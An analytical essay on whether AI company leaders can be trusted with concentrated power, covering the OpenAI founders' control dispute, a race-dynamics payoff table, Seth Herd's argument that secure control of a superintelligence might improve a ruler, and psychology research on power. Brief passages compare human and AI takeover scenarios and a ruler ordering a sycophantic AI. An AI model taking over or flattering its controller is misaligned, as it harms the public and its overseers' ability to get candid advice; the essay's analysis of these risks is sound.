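# Can AI Firms Be Trusted with Concentrated Wealth and Power? Benevolent Control and the Winner-Takes-All Race

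## What are the two claims, and what do their terms mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of companies in the United States and China lead the effort to build it. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some of their leaders expect to then build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several of these companies say they exist to benefit the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and was valued at $852 billion by the time of AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Whether others can safely leave that much wealth and power with such firms, and with the few people who run them, depends largely on two claims.

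The trust claim is that a well-meaning controller of transformative AI would use it for the public's benefit and would stay well-meaning. A controller is the person or small group whose instructions a powerful AI follows. The first part of the claim could be true without the second, since a controller might govern generously for ten years and then stop meaning well. How long someone must stay well-meaning depends on the kind of power they hold. An American president has to do so for four or eight years, but a controller with secure power, which no rival, subject or successor can take away, would have to do so for as long as the power lasted.

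The race claim is that a winner-takes-all prize drives developers towards speed, concentration and self-interest, whatever their intentions. In a winner-takes-all contest, the first or best competitor gets nearly the whole reward. If AI turns out to be an ordinary industry in which several firms prosper, the premise of the race claim is false. Both claims also make the large assumption that the AI does what its controller wants. Getting it to do so is a separate problem.

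### Wealth, control of a firm, and unchecked power

People arguing about AI companies easily confuse being very rich, running a company and ruling over people. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, revealed in court in 2026 that his stake in the company is worth about $30 billion, AP reported. Wealth like this buys influence, but it does not by itself let a shareholder decide what a company trains or releases.

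Control of a firm is the ability to make those decisions, or to appoint the people who make them. It can be weaker in practice than formal powers suggest. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but within days he had his job back and two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had lost their seats.

Controlling a company is different from having unchecked power over society. Even a chief executive who firmly controls a company answers to courts, regulators and customers, and depends on staff who can quit. Concentration of power here means that a few people can make decisions for many others who cannot check or remove them. The fear is that with transformative AI, whoever controls it would no longer need the cooperation of everyone they now depend on.

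Philanthropy addresses concentrated wealth but not concentrated power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of personal fortunes in the trillions, and he and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. The pledge is a serious answer to the worry about fortunes, but it doesn't affect who directs Anthropic's models, and someone who gave away all their money could still hold dictatorial power.

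Trust in a controller can also fail in at least three ways. The controller may have had bad motives from the start and hidden them. Good motives may have changed, perhaps because of the power itself. Or competition may have overridden motives that stayed good, as when a controller wants another year of testing but a rival is about to launch. Careful vetting might catch a deceiver but would miss a person who has yet to change, while a right to remove the controller helps against both. Neither does much about competition, because any replacement, however kind, would face the same pressure.

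### What Lord Acton wrote

The standard objection to the trust claim is a sentence by the English historian Lord Acton, from a quarrel about book reviewing. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who edited the *English Historical Review*, had written a history of the papacy. Acton, a Catholic and a liberal, sent him a harsh review of two volumes of the history for the journal. An editor's note in *Acton on Moral Judgements in History* records that Acton's covering letter described the review as "the work of an enemy".

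In his follow-up letter of April 5, 1887, which the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* gives at length, Acton objected above all to Creighton's mildness about the medieval popes. Creighton had called them tolerant and enlightened, though they had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws. Acton thought this mildness rested on a principle he rejected, that historians should judge "Pope and King unlike other men", with a presumption in their favour. He replied that any presumption should be against holders of power, and should grow with their power. He then wrote, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

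People who repeat it usually drop "tends to". With those words included, the first half, unlike the second, allows exceptions, so a defender of a particular benevolent controller can claim to have found one.

Acton was giving a rule for judging people, and he supported it with cases, such as his belief that Elizabeth I had asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. He did not try to show how often power changes someone. In the next sentence of the letter, he calls nearly all great men bad, including those who have only "influence and not authority". This suggests another explanation, a selection effect, in which powerful people are worse because of who gains power and not because of what power does to them. His list of the wicked in authority includes Luther and Calvin as well as kings, so he did not exempt people with a high moral purpose.

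The historian Herbert Butterfield, in a passage reproduced by the online library Eliohs, noted that the maxim could excuse a ruler as easily as condemn one, because if power corrupts, the corrupted person is partly its victim. Acton used it only to condemn. The part of the letter most relevant to the trust claim may be the remark just before the maxim, that "historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility". Acton wanted historians to judge popes and kings severely because no court could. A controller with secure power would also be beyond the reach of courts, and severe judgment by historians would do little to help the people living under that controller.

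### The founders' quarrel over control

OpenAI exists partly because its founders had this worry about Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later disclosed in litigation between them, that if AI was going to happen anyway it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". His plan of that June, which became a trial exhibit, is an unusually clear statement of the trust claim. It proposed a foundation that would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where the right use was not obvious, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

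Two years later the founders had stopped trusting one another. They had concluded that the computing power for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or beats people at most things) would cost billions, and that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He suggested a board of perhaps sixteen people, where he would have a quarter of the influence.

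Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the research lead, replied on September 20, 2017 under the heading "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that control, but they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". They also disagreed with his argument that their greatest power was their freedom to leave, because the company would matter more than any individual in it once it was really on track to AGI. They reminded him of his own fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and questioned building a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

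This is a better argument than a complaint about Musk's character would have been, because the two men accepted that he meant what he said and located the danger in what he would later be free to do. In the same email, they told Altman that they could not make out his motives and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of financial return in two or three years had kept them from pushing on control. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018.

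OpenAI was a party to the lawsuit when it chose which emails to publish, though the court exhibits contain the same passages on control. The witnesses at the 2026 trial also had large stakes in the outcome. Altman told the jury that Musk had first asked for 90% of the equity and would not commit in writing to giving up long-term control, CTV News reported. By Altman's account, reported in Fortune (2026), when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, he suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman also said that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". Musk's case was that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. The judge accepted the jury's finding that Musk had sued too late and dismissed the claims, so the verdict does not show whose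 account of 2017 was right. The emails do show that people close to the project thought good intentions were an inadequate safeguard years before OpenAI restructured.

### What the chief executives say now

Since 2025 the heads of the leading firms have publicly said much the same about themselves. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making the decisions. Three months later he told an interviewer that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that it was somewhat random who ended up leading these companies, as Angelo reported. Pillay's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* quotes Hassabis as saying that "probably too much" responsibility rests with the people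 in charge. Altman said in August 2026 that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everybody else without a say, according to SiliconANGLE.

These statements commit nobody to anything, and the remedies tend to suit the speaker. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told an interviewer in January 2025 that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it", and recommended open-source models, which Meta was then giving away. Amodei recommends regulation, and CBS News notes that some in Silicon Valley think he exaggerates the dangers to help Anthropic's reputation and business. Still, it matters that the likeliest controllers do not ask the public to accept the trust claim, and mostly say that nobody should have to rely on it.

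They also describe being pushed by competition. Amodei told an audience in 2025 that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife". If AI is built too fast, he said, humanity may lose control, and if it is built too slowly, authoritarian countries could win. Toner, by then at Georgetown University, told Pillay of several cases in which AI teams had to cut corners and skip steps to launch before a competitor. Altman, who is in the race himself, went further and made the race claim in an April 2026 blog post, quoted by PC Gamer. He wrote that the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'" "makes people do crazy things".

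### Why two careful firms might both race

A small table with invented numbers shows how the pressure could work on people who would all prefer to be careful. Two firms compete for a prize worth 10, which goes to whoever gets there first. If there is a catastrophe, neither gets anything. If both firms are careful, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 5. If only one goes fast, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance, so it expects 8 and the careful firm expects 0. If both go fast, their chances of winning are even again but the risk of catastrophe rises to 40%, so each expects 3. In each cell, firm A's expected payoff comes first.

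| | Firm B is careful | Firm B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **Firm A goes fast** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If firm A expects firm B to be careful, A does better by going fast, getting 8 instead of 5. If A expects B to go fast, A still does better by going fast, getting 3 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both go fast. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both firms would prefer the outcome where both are careful and get 5 each, but that is not an equilibrium, because either firm could gain by switching to going fast.

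An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people who had no part in choosing it. In an AI race, the hazard externality is the part of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. The table has no column for the public, and Firm A's 8 accounts for the chance that A loses its prize but not for what everyone else would lose.

The race claim as usually stated is too strong, because intentions still matter. The table assumes that each firm values its rival's success at zero, the same as a catastrophe. If each firm would be just as pleased to see the other win safely, neither has a reason to race. The outcome is then worth 10 to each firm if both are careful, 8 if one goes fast, and 6 if both do.

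In formal models of AI races, enmity is how much worse a developer thinks it is if a rival succeeds instead of itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Well-meaning people can have high enmity. Altman wanted someone other than Google to succeed first, and Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news". Both could have held these views out of concern for humanity. In January 2018, Brockman warned Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and in the same message he proposed a major expansion of OpenAI.

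So belief in the trust claim can speed up the race, because the more firmly a founder believes that power would be safe in their own hands and unsafe in a rival's, the more reason they have to hurry. And if the race claim holds, nobody gets to choose who ends up in control, so the trust claim would have to be true of whoever wins. A founder might well deserve that trust, and might show it by stopping to test while a competitor pressed on, but in the table that founder gets 0 and the competitor gets the prize.

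## Why might absolute power leave a good person good?

Whoever wins the race may get to direct an artificial superintelligence (ASI) for as long as they like. Acton's maxim that absolute power corrupts absolutely suggests this would go badly even if the winner started out kind. Seth Herd (2026) argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that the maxim gets the cause wrong. He thinks competing for power corrupts people, while secure power "probably purifies" them.

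Herd has studied motivated reasoning, people's habit of arguing themselves into convenient beliefs. His essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write. It grew out of a month of written debate with another user, Vladimir, who posts as cousin_it. Vladimir thinks a future under one or a few people with obedient AI would probably be terrible. Both would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence.

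### Herd's argument

Herd calls someone basically good if they wish others more good than ill, and he thinks the vast majority of people meet this standard, including most psychopaths. A basically good person can still be vain, greedy and fond of being in charge. Herd grants that powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average, which he finds worrying but not a reason to despair.

He then argues that how people behave depends heavily on the circumstances they believe they are in, and that over the years these circumstances also change their character. Someone who is frightened and surrounded by rivals behaves worse than they would in safety, and gradually becomes a worse person.

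No ruler in history has been safe in Herd's sense. Most monarchs who lost their thrones risked death or torture for themselves and their families, so gaining power gave them more to fear. Power also made them ignorant, because their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. But nobody could overthrow a controller with a loyal superintelligence, and that controller would not need anyone's labour and could get a true answer to any question by asking.

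Herd concludes that a basically good person with absolute power would probably improve over decades or centuries. He imagines the ruler hearing himself called a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and asking the AI whether his critics have a point. After enough of this, Herd expects most people to arrive at "roughly libertarian utilitarianism", wanting others to be happy and free while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. Elsewhere he guesses that Sam Altman, whom he says he does not trust, would probably produce a very good future as permanent god-emperor.

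Herd uses "purifies" to mean that reflection makes a person's beliefs and values more coherent. Reflection therefore makes people better if their values are already good on balance, and worse if they are bad on balance, so the argument depends on the opening claim about ordinary people.

Herd estimates a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person gains lasting control of a superintelligence, and a 1 to 10% chance that a truly horrible person gets control and a horrible future follows. These estimates leave almost no room for a mediocre future. He says he cannot picture someone choosing a universe of suburbs or corporate boardrooms and never changing their mind, but he calls this "an awfully weak means of reasoning". There is no record of past cases to check such numbers against. Herd found almost no other close analysis of the question, though people may have discussed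 it more than they have published. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a post on a related question, recalled that it was a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering.

The gamble could be a bad one even on Herd's numbers. Suppose a good future is worth 1 and a very bad one is worth minus *k*, where zero is a future with nothing good or bad in it. The gamble has positive expected value only if *k* is below 9 at a 10% risk, or below 99 at a 1% risk. Someone who thinks a sadist's permanent rule is 100 times as bad as a good future is good should refuse the gamble even at Herd's most favourable odds.

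He calls the whole matter "far too uncertain to bet the future on" and does not recommend taking those odds if there is a better choice. He would rather slow AI down or pause it, and he thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, because a sadist would be less likely to have full control. He favors concentrated power mostly in comparison with giving everyone AI that could invent superweapons.

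### Serfs, famines and rubber

Herd offers only thin historical evidence that past cruelty came from circumstances. He describes the Russian nobles of the last decades of serfdom as selfish but rarely sadistic. Freeing their serfs would have impoverished them, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble faced ruin and demanded more from the peasants. He concludes that the nobles cared about their serfs a little, but less than they cared about the money. But Herd says that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, so the example illustrates his idea but does little to support it.

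Herd's point about famine is stronger. He estimates that famines caused by mismanagement under dictators killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. A Soviet party chief in the Ryazan region assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production. He did it by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed in the following years, and he then killed himself. Herd thinks Mao's campaign against sparrows was a similar blunder. An honest and competent adviser would have warned both leaders, and a superintelligence would have no career to protect by lying.

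The estimate depends, as Herd says, on how one counts deaths that a ruler did not want but was willing to accept. This is a large exception. A ruler who takes grain from a starving province may know what will happen there, and better information would not stop him. On Herd's account, he would stop if he had so much grain that he had no reason to take the province's.

Herd and cousin_it both use the case of Leopold II of Belgium. Herd says the king's agents brutalised the Congo out of greed for rubber, and that abundance would remove such greed. Cousin_it points out that Leopold was good to the Belgians at the same time, and concludes that rulers treat people according to how much more powerful they are than those people, regardless of other circumstances. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the Congo had the rubber and its people, unlike the Belgians, had no parliament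 or courts to restrain the king.

Cousin_it doubts that it would help the public if a ruler needed nothing from them, because the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans and treated them terribly. Herd answers that the settlers wanted Native Americans' land, and that a ruler with whole galaxies to use would not need anybody's land. Cousin_it replies that a ruler this rich might still not spend his surplus on existing people. He could create new creatures that he liked better, or select some humans and discard the rest.

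A commenter on Herd's essay called the argument wishful thinking. Herd had shown that powerful people hurt others for profit or pleasure and seldom for the sake of hurting them. The commenter objected that this is what evil normally is, and that plenty of people feel the same temptations and don't act on them. Herd replied that he was describing a world where profit no longer matters, and that even the powerful usually have more empathy than sadism. He may be right about how powerful people would behave once they had nothing to gain by cruelty. But the objection weakens the claim that they would become better people, since they might stop doing harm only because they no longer gained from it.

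Tom Davidson, who is less friendly to human rulers than Herd, has independently made part of Herd's case. His *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) is a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson expects anyone who seizes the world to be more narcissistic and psychopathic than average, but adds that such people often mistreat others as a means to something else. A world leader with advanced technology and material abundance would have less reason to do so, and might act more morally once their power was secure. Abundance would not remove the motive for sadism or revenge, however, and partly for this reason Davidson leaned towards thinking that a takeover by a person would be worse than one by an AI.

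Herd doubts that anyone can hold a grudge for centuries. He may be right, but a ruler could act on his grudges in the first week. Herd says he is mainly trying to predict the long-run outcome, and he admits that the transition could be rough. People now alive would spend their lives in that transition, and if a ruler regretted a massacre three hundred years later, his regret would not help the victims.

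### What generosity would cost

The most persuasive part of the case is that a ruler who is rich enough could make everyone else rich too, even with only a little goodwill. This doesn't require anyone's character to improve.

Suppose a ruler cares about other people's gains one-thousandth as much as about his own. He will help them if their gain, divided by a thousand, is greater than his loss. A noble with these values would not give up 100 to bring his serfs benefits worth 1,000, because he counts their gain as only 1. If a superintelligence let him provide the same benefits by giving up only 0.5, he would help them without any change in his values.

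World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. If AI raised it 1,000-fold, to $110,000 trillion, a controller who gave away 1% and kept the rest would be giving $1,100 trillion a year. Divided equally among some 8.3 billion people, that is about $130,000 each, ten times today's average output per person. The table gives the yearly gift per person for other rates of growth and other shares.

| World output | Controller gives 1% | Controller gives 6% | Controller gives 10% |
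|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | $1,300 | $8,000 | $13,000 |
| 100 times today's | $13,000 | $80,000 | $130,000 |
| 1,000 times today's | $130,000 | $800,000 | $1.3 million |

How well everyone else lives would depend on economic growth as much as on the controller's kindness. If output were ten times today's, a controller who gave away 1% would leave everyone else poor unless they had other income. Each person's share would also shrink if the population grew, which it might do enormously if the controller counted digital minds as people.

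Scott Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, gives a cheerful version of the same argument. He is writing for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years to get rich before AI makes everyone's place in society permanent. Alexander tells them that Dario Amodei has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst they can expect is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. He is partly joking, and he thinks rule by a few oligarchs is unlikely anyway. *On owning galaxies* disputes the underlying assumption that today's property rights will survive superintelligence, and argues that people who expect to trade their OpenAI shares for galaxies suffer from "a huge lack of imagination". A pledge to donate wealth has the same weakness, since a controller whom no court could compel would give only what he still wanted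 to.

His motives might not be so simple. The arithmetic works only if he has some goodwill towards people in general, no stronger wish to dominate them, and no other project that could use up everything he owns. In the example with the noble, suppose the ruler isn't a sadist but enjoys being the only person with a palace, and that being far above everyone else is worth 2 to him. He then loses 2.5 in all by helping them, for a gain that he still counts as 1, so he keeps the money.

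Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, examines the third assumption and accepts that the case for optimism has some merit. A second yacht pleases its owner less than the first, and a hundredth hardly at all, while saving a hundredth life is worth about as much as saving the first. As people get richer, then, they should spend a growing share of each extra dollar on others. But selfish wants do not always run out. A ruler might like the idea of a thousand blissful copies of himself and like two thousand twice as much. He might collect galaxies, keep building shrines to himself, or want larger monuments than a rival's.

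MacAskill and Moorhouse also look at how much billionaires give now. Billionaires own around $16 trillion. At a 5% return they could spend $800 billion a year without touching the principal, and they give about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. This is weak evidence that extreme wealth doesn't turn people into altruists. It is less damaging to the cheap-generosity argument, which works even if controllers give only 1%. If they gave 6% and the money went equally to everyone, each person would get about $800,000 a year in the last row of the table. But billionaires don't give equally to everyone, and a controller might spend his 6% on opera houses or a favourite church.

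Cousin_it replies that rich societies could already prevent much homelessness and don't. He treats history as an upper limit on how good people are by nature, and he puts that limit quite low. He also thinks competing rulers can spend any amount of wealth on the contest, so abundance never arrives. Herd thinks such intense competition would be brief, and that 1% of a fast-growing total would still be more than people have ever had. If cousin_it is right, a ruler who gives away 1% may lose to one who gives nothing. The argument that rulers will be generous because giving is cheap therefore works best with a single ruler, who has no reason to fear falling behind.

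### Would a safe ruler reflect?

Herd's larger claim, that the ruler would improve, depends on the ruler doing some uncomfortable thinking, but safety might make him complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong and entertainment and shopping have failed to distract them. A superintelligence could provide distractions that never failed. Some people have used the extra wealth and leisure of the past few centuries to work on their characters, but many others have spent their free time on entertainment such as television.

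If the ruler were three years old and the AI gave him whatever he asked for, he would meet no difficulty and would not mature unless he asked to. It would be surprising if he grew into the best version of himself. The comparison is unfair to Herd, because an adult has a formed character and knows more about what to ask for. Still, an adult with unlimited power would, like the child, no longer have anyone who could refuse him.

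Herd relies on long stretches of time, and time does help if the only question is whether the ruler will ever ask the AI to help him become wiser. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he asks on any given day, he is about 97% likely to have asked within a century. But suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that he does something to himself or to the AI that rules out ever asking, such as ordering it never to question a certain doctrine. The chance that he asks first is then only 50%, however long he lives. If he is three times as likely to rule out asking as to ask on any given day, the chance falls to 25%.

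Herd thinks the bad turn is unlikely, because a ruler who bound himself to a doctrine would give up freedom for nothing. He argues that the ruler would probably have to ask a superintelligence for flattery and would remember asking, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing. But in a footnote he accepts that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead rulers to explicitly tell their AI to be sycophantic. This is a serious concession, because his whole account of moral growth depends on a candid adviser. Cousin_it thinks that rulers have always wanted yes-men and now want a yes-man AI. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on the government.

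Honesty would not be enough, because an adviser who tells only the truth still chooses which truths to bring up. If the AI points out each contradiction between what the ruler said today and what he said yesterday, it may nudge him towards the consistent ethics that Herd expects. It could just as truthfully tell him that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist. The order of questions can also change a person's answers, so every conversation with a far more intelligent adviser would push his views in some direction. Herd himself expects such advice to be powerful, since he thinks a good person with scruples about seizing power would get over them once an AI explained that the alternative was disaster.

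Many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator with nothing else to fear might reshape a whole culture to keep people's opinion of him high. Herd agrees that this is a concern, but he thinks it puts far less strain on a person than the prospect of a coup that would end with his family being tortured. He adds that wanting approval could make a ruler behave better, because the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want. The ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire him, but Herd replies that admiration obtained this way would not satisfy the ruler's wish to be admired. He may be right, though past dictators seem to have accepted a great deal of insincere praise.

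It remains unclear why reflection should end in libertarian utilitarianism. Most people don't care very much whether their values are consistent. Herd's confidence that a ruler would tire of unimaginative futures seems similar to the confidence a devout Christian might have that anyone who lived for centuries would turn to God. He calls libertarian utilitarianism the rational conclusion of motives that most people have, but he offers no evidence that people who reflect for a long time tend to reach it.

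When another user put this to him, Herd softened his position. He said that he did not expect anyone's values to change, and that the average person's existing values, applied with great power and intelligence, would be good enough. In his view, the ruler would only need to tell the AI to make people's lives better. This is more plausible than his essay's claim that the ruler's values on taking control are unlikely to decide the long-term outcome, but it no longer relies on the idea that power "purifies". The case then depends on generosity requiring little sacrifice, and on the ruler having enough goodwill when they take control. Herd thinks that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are overrepresented among the powerful.

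### Would a few controllers agree on what is good?

A ruler can mean well and be wrong about what is good for people. Cousin_it imagines one who sincerely believes in conversion therapy for gay people, or who tries to create a New Soviet Man. Herd expects basically good people to allow free speech and thought, because directly controlling other minds seems obviously evil to him. But he lists among the main risks a well-meaning ruler who never corrects a huge moral mistake, such as failing to recognise that some AIs have feelings. A ruler may also find it hard to tell helping people from remaking them. When someone asked Herd how a kind ruler would deal with selfish people, he suggested making good behaviour more enjoyable, but then wondered whether anyone should design such incentives at all.

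MacAskill and Moorhouse set a higher standard than Herd does, asking whether the future would achieve most of its possible value. A surprising number of their draft readers thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of meeting this standard, by working out what is truly valuable and then wanting to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree, first because few people have the right kind of motive. Someone may want to help the poor, and believe this is best, without wanting to do whatever is best even if it turns out to be something else. Only the second wish would make a ruler follow an argument to a conclusion he disliked. Suppose you strongly suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would no longer think it right to spend money on your partner's birthday present. You would probably buy it anyway. Similarly, politicians choose advisers who share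 their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice.

Their second argument is a dilemma about morality. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the complete truth is likely to seem strange to most people, and a ruler might learn it and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, nothing leads different people to the same answer. Two people could agree that only happiness matters and still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of mind should have it, and which experiences are best.

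People from very different cultures agree on health and prosperity, but MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement doesn't show that people want the same things in the end. They compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever direction each takes, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. With a superintelligence, a ruler could take moral reflection far enough to end up with very different values from other people.

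Herd could accept much of this and still call the future good. He counts a future as good if the people living in it approve of it and many of today's most thoughtful people would too. He says that if a ruler spent a large part, but not all, of the available resources on what everyone wants, the result might be a "moral tragedy" compared with the best outcome and an enormous victory compared with the failures. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, assuming that humanity survives, at only 5 to 10% of what it might be. Much of the gap between this figure and Herd's 90 to 99% exists because they are measuring different things.

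Suppose a ruler could guarantee ten billion years of paradise on Earth, with almost everyone living better than the luckiest person ever has, provided nobody uses anything outside the solar system. Most rulers would probably accept, and so would most voters. Yet if a happy life in another galaxy matters as much as one on Earth, they would have given up almost all the good that humanity could ever do. People who think a flourishing Earth is enough will see no catastrophe here, and others may doubt that the arrangement would last, given how much people like to explore. But a perfectly kind ruler could accept the offer, and no check on corruption would catch the mistake.

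MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about bargaining. If most people wanted an ordinary sort of utopia and a minority wanted as many happy beings as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other galaxies. Each would get almost everything it wanted. But the minority needs something to bargain with, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentration of power among the main obstacles. If only a few people are in charge, they may not include anyone who holds the right moral view.

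Suppose, for illustration, that 1 person in 100 would come to hold the right view and act on it. If one person chosen at random rules the world, there is a 1% chance that the view has any power. With five randomly chosen rulers the chance is about 5%, and with 300 it is about 95%.

One advantage of concentrating power is that a single ruler has no rivals to exchange threats with. When power is shared, someone could threaten to torture animals, for instance, unless a person who cares about animals pays them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small risk of people carrying out such threats could destroy much of the future's value. But a single ruler might be the sadist whom Herd fears, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates do not cover that case. Moorhouse explained in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that they left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument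 focused, although they did not think such futures very unlikely.

A small group might seem a reasonable compromise, since its members could restrain one another and would bring more than one set of values. But the calculation above assumed that they were chosen at random. Five people who had built their careers at the same few AI companies would probably agree with one another far more than five strangers would, and they would be less likely to notice their shared mistakes.

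## Does power corrupt people, or do ruthless people gain power?

If a company's managers lie more than its clerks, promotion may have changed them, or the company may have promoted people who already lied. Each explanation affects the trust claim differently. A kind founder who gains control of a superintelligence may not stay kind if power changes people. If ruthless people are better at getting power, a kind founder would stay kind but would be less likely to win. Both explanations could be true, and Acton's letter contains hints of each.

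Observing powerful people isn't enough to show whether power made them ruthless or ruthlessness helped them gain power. Psychologists therefore assign power at random, for instance by making some volunteers the boss in a game or asking them to write about a time when they had power over somebody. Because chance decides who gets the power, the powerful group should not start out any more ruthless than the other group. However, the power in these experiments is slight and usually lasts less than an hour.

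### Power makes people bolder

In 2003 the psychologist Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed the approach-inhibition theory, which soon became the main framework for research on how power affects people. According to the theory, people move between pursuing rewards and guarding against threats, and power pushes them towards pursuing rewards because they can get more of what they want and fewer people can punish them. The theory predicts that powerful people will notice rewards, think quickly and automatically, feel good and act without much restraint. People without power should notice threats, think more carefully, feel anxious and hold back.

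Sabey and colleagues (2025), in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, tested these predictions with a meta-analysis that pooled 1,712 effect sizes (measures of how strongly power is linked to an outcome) from 813 separate samples, with 269,534 participants. The results supported the theory. Power was more strongly linked to the pursuit of rewards than to a loss of caution, and it affected behaviour largely through people's feelings and less through what they noticed or how they thought.

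Boldness can serve good or bad ends. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder*, lead researcher Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". Powerful people helped others and spoke up more, but they were also more aggressive, took more risks and were more likely to sexually harass people. If he is right, power would make a kind person act on that kindness more, but also worry less about danger. Even a kind controller is poorly placed to judge whether a new AI is safe to release if they feel cheerful and think mainly about rewards.

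There are reasons to be cautious about this research. In studies of people who already hold power, being bold and cheerful may have helped them gain it. Some experimental results have also not replicated well. A 2009 study with 113 participants compared social power, meaning influence over others, with personal power, meaning freedom from other people's influence, and found that both made people more inclined to pursue rewards. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”* repeated the experiment with 295 participants and did not find this effect. It partly reproduced a second result, about stereotyping, but the effect was much smaller.

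### Helping others when nobody is watching

Boldness could lead people to give more or to take more. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effect sizes from 48 papers, covering 14,871 participants. In these experiments, researchers temporarily made people feel powerful, then measured how much they helped, donated or cooperated. Overall, power had no significant effect. It made little difference whether researchers gave people a role with power or asked them to remember having it.

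The average combines very different results for public and private behaviour. Zhu and colleagues measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. When other people could see the behaviour, *g* was 0.75, so the average powerful participant helped more than about 77% of the powerless ones. When nobody could see it, *g* was −0.37, so the average powerful participant helped less than about 64% of the powerless ones. The 95% confidence interval for the private result runs from −0.76 to 0.02, which just includes zero. The evidence that power makes people less generous in private is therefore suggestive at best, but the difference between public and private behaviour is much clearer.

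These figures are less reliable than they look. They are based on only 10 effects for public behaviour and 13 for private behaviour, all from samples that the researchers class as Eastern. Four of the public effects, including the three largest, come from a thesis and a journal article whose experiments have identical numbers of participants and identical shares of women, so the meta-analysis may have counted two experiments twice. Half of the public effects come from studies that appealed to participants' own interests, and such appeals also made powerful people more helpful. Several private effects are listed as negative even though their confidence intervals are mostly or entirely positive, which looks like a mistake in reversing signs.

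If the split between the public and private experiments is real, it matters a good deal for a controller with secure power. The obvious explanation is that powerful people help in public because a good reputation protects their position. A controller whom nobody could remove would not need that protection, and could also decide what the public saw. His situation would be closer to the private experiments, even if the whole world were watching him. Today's chief executives are in the news every week and depend on customers and staff, so their generosity would be weak evidence of how they would act once they needed nobody.

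Two other studies suggest that power can make people more helpful. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports this effect even for helpful acts that could not improve the helper's standing. In *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality*, an experiment with 199 people, those given power felt more grateful than those who lacked it, and gratitude made them more willing to return favours. A ruler who returned favours would mostly benefit the people who helped him win. In a separate survey of 193 people, those who felt powerful were also more willing to help when they had no favour to return, but a survey cannot show that power was the cause.

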